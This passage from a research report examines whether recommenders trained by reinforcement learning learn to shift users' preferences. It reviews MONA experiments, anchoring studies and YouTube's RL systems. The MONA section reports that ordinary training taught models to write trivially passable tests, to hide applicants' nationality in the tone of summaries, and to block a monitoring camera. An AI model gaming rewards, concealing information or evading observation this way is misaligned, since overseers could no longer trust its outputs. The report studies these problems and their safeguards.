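for its current step alone. Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must make the estimate without observing what the action led to. In the last example, an editor who expected C to bring users back might give it an approval of 0.1. C would then score 0.55 and beat A, although the recommender had not learned from anyone's return visits.

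Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA protects people by removing the agent's incentive to influence later states or rewards by any route, including through users' preferences. Any foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent learns to influence people's tastes over time only if the overseer approves of the steps involved.

The DeepMind team compared *MONA* with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests and for passing code, but not for how thoroughly the tests covered the problem. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. For example, when asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested the same already sorted list ten times and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. With *MONA*, the model earned less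 of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, a language model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each applicant based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scored one point and a wrong one scored minus one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded this because the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. With *MONA*, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

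In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while with *MONA* it learned to push in one. *MONA* also trained an agent that always blocked the camera at the start to stop doing so, which shows that the method did more than keep the agent from discovering this strategy.

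None of these settings involves a recommender, real people or preferences that change. The closest is a variation on the loan task in which the team based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent then learned to sway the copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval now depended on the results of the action, which the method is supposed to avoid. A video platform could make a similar mistake if it called a prediction of future watch time "approval" and kept updating the prediction from what users later watched.

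*MONA* also leaves an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgment, and it does not prevent misconduct that is rewarded within a single step. The paper gives sycophancy as an example. The method would therefore have done little to protect the simulated therapy users in Williams and colleagues' study, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement as soon as they received it. The DeepMind team does not recommend *MONA* for current systems, where it expects developers to notice and correct most such problems. It presents the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

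### When the overseer is a learned model

The approval in the camera experiment came from an ideal solution that the researchers could calculate, but a platform would have to learn its approval signal from data. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried learning approval in the same grid. He first confirmed the original contrast using data that the DeepMind team had released for a neural network version of the experiment.

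| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| *MONA* with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| *MONA* with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never cheated, but it rarely did the task either. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his results come from single runs. These results don't show whether longer training would have made the agent competent or taught it to cheat.

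Heath lists content recommendation as one area where researchers could test the method next. He expects the main difficulty to be obtaining an approval signal that reflects "genuine user value" instead of engagement. An overseer who provided one would have to judge which long-run effects on a user are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt had set out to avoid making that judgment about changes in preferences.

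## Evidence from people and deployed platforms

Training can reward a real recommender for changing its users only if its recommendations can change what people like, its training counts rewards that arrive after the change, and the changed users bring in more of those rewards. The evidence on these conditions comes from laboratory experiments, companies' accounts of their own systems, and experiments on live feeds.

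### Showing people a predicted rating

Some recommenders show a person a predicted rating for an item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether this number affects the rating the person then gives (*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, 2013). They expected *anchoring*, the tendency of a judgment to stay close to a number seen beforehand. An earlier workshop version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011), describes three experiments.

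In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a sitcom they had not seen before and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. The researchers showed most of them a rating of 1.5 or 4.5, assigned at random, and presented it as the system's prediction for them. Some saw it before watching and others just before rating. The researchers told one group that the system was in an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative.

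| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before watching, from a tentative system | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. The gap of 0.70 was 0.71 standard deviations, conventionally a medium to large effect. It was not significantly larger than the gap among people who saw the number only after watching. The researchers conclude that the number probably affected how people arrived at a rating rather than how they experienced the episode.

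The paper also concludes that people discount a system they consider unreliable, based on the gap of 0.25 not being statistically significant. But the lack of significance does not show that this gap was smaller than the gap of 0.70. The two gaps differ by 0.45 points, with a standard error of about 0.35, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives the effect for the tentative system as 0.16 standard deviations, while its own averages imply about 0.27.

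The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. The system predicted each person's rating of a show they had not seen, and the researchers displayed that prediction unchanged, raised by 1.5 points, lowered by 1.5 points or not at all. Relative to the original prediction, people who saw a raised number rated the show 0.52 points higher (0.53 standard deviations) than people who saw a lowered one. This was about 17 percent of the 3-point difference between the displayed numbers.

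In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers altered the predictions by various amounts up to 1.5 points. On average, ratings shifted in proportion to the alteration, but people varied widely. The correlation between the alteration and the shift averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87.

Anchoring could also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone who would have given a show 4 stars sees a prediction of 3 and moves 17 percent of the way toward it. The rating becomes 3.83, and the system's measured error falls from 1 to 0.83 although it has learned nothing about the person. The second experiment found no such drop in error. A pull of 17 percent should have reduced the spread of ratings around the true predictions from 0.94 to about 0.78, but the spread was 0.96 among people who saw those predictions. With about 50 people in each group, the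 experiment may have been too small to detect the reduction.

### Cues, trust and songs

Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, found a similar effect with music. Thirty listeners used three recommenders, which were right about their tastes 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender indicated whether the listener would like it. The listener then rated the excerpt from 1 to 9. Cheung and colleagues already knew which songs each listener liked.

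Cues that predicted dislike lowered ratings of liked songs by 0.78 points, and cues that predicted liking raised ratings of disliked songs by 0.55. Listeners began to trust the more accurate systems more within the first ten songs.

The evidence that trust changed the cues' influence is weaker. In the main analysis, the cues had about the same effect whichever system gave them. Cheung and colleagues then adjusted each song's ratings for the rating it received under the 50 percent system. With this adjustment, listeners rated the same songs 0.26 points lower after a dislike cue from the most accurate system than after one from the least accurate. There was no such difference for like cues. The effect needs replication because it appeared only in the second analysis, for one kind of cue and among 30 people.

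### Ratings and lasting preferences

Whether these experiments changed anyone's preferences depends partly on what a preference is. Adomavicius and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling a fixed one. On this view, a different rating can be a different preference. A skeptic could reply that people liked the show just as much and only changed the number they reported. That reply is less convincing if recommendations also affect how much people are willing to pay for items, as reported in the abstract of an ERIM talk, *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*.

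The models in earlier sections require a change that lasts long enough to affect later choices. The rating experiments measured people's responses within minutes and varied the system's prediction about an item, not which items people saw over time. They show that a recommender can influence how people judge what they have just watched or heard, but not that a series of recommendations gives people new tastes.

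### YouTube's policy-gradient recommender

Some deployed recommenders learn from delayed rewards. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-documented example, a YouTube system trained with a version of REINFORCE, the algorithm used in the unit tests. A neural network summarizes the user's history, then assigns a probability to each of millions of videos. A recommended video gets no reward if the user doesn't click it. If the user watches it, training counts the immediate reward and those from the next 4 to 10 hours.

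The system is one of several programs that nominate videos, and a separate ranking model selects and orders the ones users see. If the system learned to favor a video for its effect on later viewing, the ranking model could still leave it out.

YouTube couldn't let the program try recommendations on users and update itself immediately, so it trained the program on records of what earlier recommenders had shown. Without a correction for this feedback, the program learns to recommend each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the earlier recommenders chose it. If they chose a video with a reward of 1 nine times as often as one with a reward of 2, the program would recommend the worse video 82 percent of the time.

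Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each recorded recommendation by

π(a | s) / β(a | s),

where π is the probability that the new policy would show video a to a user with history s, and β is the estimated probability that the earlier systems would. In a live test, this correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that came from outside the videos the old program nominated most.

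A further correction accounts for YouTube showing many videos at once. If the program draws K videos independently, a video with probability π on each draw has a 1 − (1 − π)^K chance of appearing at least once. Optimizing this chance multiplies each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1). With K = 16, the multiplier is about 14 when π is 1 percent but only about 0.6 when π is 20 percent. Training therefore stops favoring a video once it is likely to appear, which leaves room for others.

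### What the watch-time gains measure

Chen and colleagues tested each change on part of YouTube's traffic.

| Change | Watch time | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some partly random recommendations | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Correcting for what earlier recommenders showed | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Correcting for showing many videos at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |

For someone who watches an hour a day, the largest gain is about half a minute. Each test used the latest production system as its control, so the gains can't simply be added together.

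None of these results shows that the long horizon increased watch time, because both groups in each test had the same reward function. The measured gains came from changes in which videos YouTube nominated. The researchers also ran simulations, but assumed that recommendations did not affect the user. Rawat (2026) also notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the YouTube paper never isolates the benefit of accounting for how a recommendation affects the user's later state.

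Another team from Google and YouTube did compare long-term with myopic recommendations, in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019). Their method, SlateQ, estimates the long-run engagement that would follow if the user chose each video. It combines these estimates into a value for the whole slate by using a model of which video the user is likely to choose. The team reports that SlateQ produced significantly more engagement than myopic recommendations in a live experiment on YouTube's homepage.

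This result shows that planning ahead can increase engagement on a real platform, but the increase could come about in several ways. Ie and colleagues suggest that a recommender might accept less engagement at first to learn what interests a user, or to leave the user more satisfied. A recommender that gave users new tastes could produce the same gain.

### Learning a plan from another policy's records

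Both YouTube systems learned from what happened after earlier recommendations, and this limits how easily they could discover a plan with several steps. Suppose that the two days in the two-item example are two visits on the same evening, so that both fall within the period YouTube counts. The earlier recommender showed B on the second visit with probability q, regardless of what it had shown on the first. The average rewards in its records would then be:

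- 0.4 + 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.9 + 0.3q for showing B first
- 0.5 + 0.4q + 0.5(1 − q) = 1.0 − 0.1q for showing A first.

B looks like the better first choice only if q exceeds one quarter. If the old recommender seldom showed B on the second visit, its records would rarely include the clicks that make the plan worthwhile. Chen and colleagues' correction doesn't solve this, because it adjusts for the current choice but not for later ones, to keep training stable. Ie and colleagues' live system had a similar limit. It estimated what would follow each video under the existing policy, then improved on that policy by one step.

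Repeated retraining can overcome this limit. The records still show that users who have just seen B click it with probability 0.8, so the new policy learns to show B again to those users. As long as it sometimes shows B first, its own records will contain more pairs of B followed by B, and the next round of training will give more credit to the first showing. YouTube's program trained continuously on data less than a day old.

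*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on Chen and colleagues' method and adjusts for a series of choices by multiplying their weights. In the example, a full adjustment would credit showing B first with all 1.2 clicks once the new policy had learned to show B again next, even if the old recommender rarely did so. However, the multiplied weights can become so extreme that a few records dominate the training. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the combined weight is 1,024.

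### Reinforcement learning on other platforms

Rawat found that field applications of reinforcement learning are rare outside games, robotics and language models, and that few are adequately documented. His survey describes two more systems that plan for later rewards on large platforms, but those rewards depend on changes in users in only one of them.

Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send or drop some of its notifications. The reward combined several measures of activity and interaction, with a penalty for each notification sent. The new policy replaced one trained by supervised learning, which could not capture a notification's long-term value. The change increased activity and meaningful interactions.

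Before training such a policy, Facebook's software checks whether the problem calls for planning ahead. It looks for a recorded feature of the user's situation that responds to the system's actions and also predicts reward. If there is none, a method that considers only immediate effects is enough. In effect, the software checks for a possible instrumental control incentive on the user's state. The feature could be how recently someone opened the app, so finding one doesn't mean that notifications change preferences.

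In live tests, Facebook's policies initially performed as well as the old system and improved as they trained on more of their own data. The improvement could have come from better estimates or from users gradually becoming more responsive to notifications, and engagement figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, used reinforcement learning to promote new products. In a one-week test in January 2021, page views of new items rose by 8.67 percent and the value of their sales by 18.03 percent. The system planned over the early life of a product, using records of the product's exposure, clicks and sales rather than a particular shopper's history. So it might learn that early exposure helps a product sell later, but it couldn't learn a plan for changing an individual shopper.

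### Experiments on feeds and attitudes

A feed experiment randomly assigns some users of a platform to a different way of selecting or ranking posts, then compares their attitudes with those of other users. Researchers have run such experiments on Meta's platforms during an election, on YouTube's recommendations and on X, where one experiment changed the ranking of posts expressing partisan hostility. Because assignment is random, these experiments provide good evidence of whether a feed affects attitudes, but they provide little evidence of why the feed came to select the posts it did.

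If moving hostile posts down the feed makes people less hostile toward the other party, then the original feed was making them more hostile than they would otherwise have been. But it may have ranked those posts highly only because they get immediate clicks, as a myopic recommender would. To show that training rewarded the change in attitudes, researchers would also need evidence that more hostile users brought in more reward later and that training counted this reward.

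A feed experiment that finds no effect doesn't rule out learned influence either, because, as with the chatbots, the average can hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed moved 2 percent of its users by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average would change by only 0.2 points. With 10,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.28 points, so the experiment would probably miss the effect.

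A study can also miss a recommender's influence by measuring the wrong outcome. A recommender trained on watch time could gain by giving someone a taste for longer videos or a particular game, which a survey about politics would not detect. A short experiment could also miss a change that takes months, although a policy trained to maximize reward over only a few hours would have less opportunity to learn to cause such a change.

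### A direct test of learned influence

None of these studies shows that a recommender learned to change its users because doing so increased its reward. Ie and colleagues came closest by comparing long-horizon recommendations with myopic ones, but they report a gain in engagement, which doesn't measure whether people's tastes changed. Chen and colleagues gave both groups the same reward function. The rating experiments studied how people responded to predictions that the researchers had chosen or altered, so no learner could benefit from influencing the people.

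A direct test would randomly assign users of one platform to two recommenders that differ only in their training horizon. One would learn from immediate responses and the other from rewards over a longer period. Both would use the same kind of network, the same catalog and the same definition of engagement.

The researchers would measure preferences away from the feed, before the experiment and several times afterward. For example, they could offer everyone the same varied set of videos in random order. They should leave out predicted ratings, which could sway people's answers. They should also make clear that the answers won't affect anyone's recommendations, because Cen and colleagues found that people change their behavior when they expect an algorithm to learn from it. A final measurement, after both groups had spent some weeks on the same feed, would show whether any difference lasted.

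In the two-item example, users of the long-horizon recommender would click less on the first day and more on the second. They would also choose B more often when the researchers offered it outside the feed. A real platform could show any of several patterns.

| Long-horizon group compared with the myopic group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More engagement, but the same tastes | The recommender learned more about its users or brought them back more often |
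| Different tastes, but no more engagement as a result | The change in tastes was a side effect |
| Different tastes and more engagement later, with no loss at first | Learned influence, or a side effect that happened to pay |
| Different tastes and more engagement later, after a loss at first | Learned influence is more likely |

Even the last pattern would leave some doubt, because a recommender might accept an early loss to learn what people like, and change their tastes only by accident. A third group could help settle this. Its recommender would also plan ahead, but its training would exclude rewards gained through changes in users' preferences, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose. If this recommender did not accept the early loss, that would be evidence that the original one had accepted it for the effect on users. But researchers would need a model of users to work out which rewards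 to exclude, and errors in that model could also explain the difference. If people did come to like B, researchers would still have to ask whether their tastes had changed or they had only discovered that they liked it.

Each recommender would also need to learn from its own users. In an ordinary live test, the new policy serves few people, so nearly all its training data come from users of the old one. Chen and colleagues note that this was true of their test of the correction for earlier recommenders. A policy trained this way has little chance to learn from the people it has changed. In their test of partly random recommendations, Chen and colleagues separated some of the data by reserving 5 percent of users for each of the two policies, but both policies also trained on data from the remaining 90 percent. A test of learned influence would need to separate the data more fully and let both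 policies retrain many times.

The preference surveys would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, which is about a tenth of the anchoring effect in the second television experiment. A platform with millions of users could recruit that many. Outside researchers could run the surveys, but only the company could train the two recommenders and assign its users to them.
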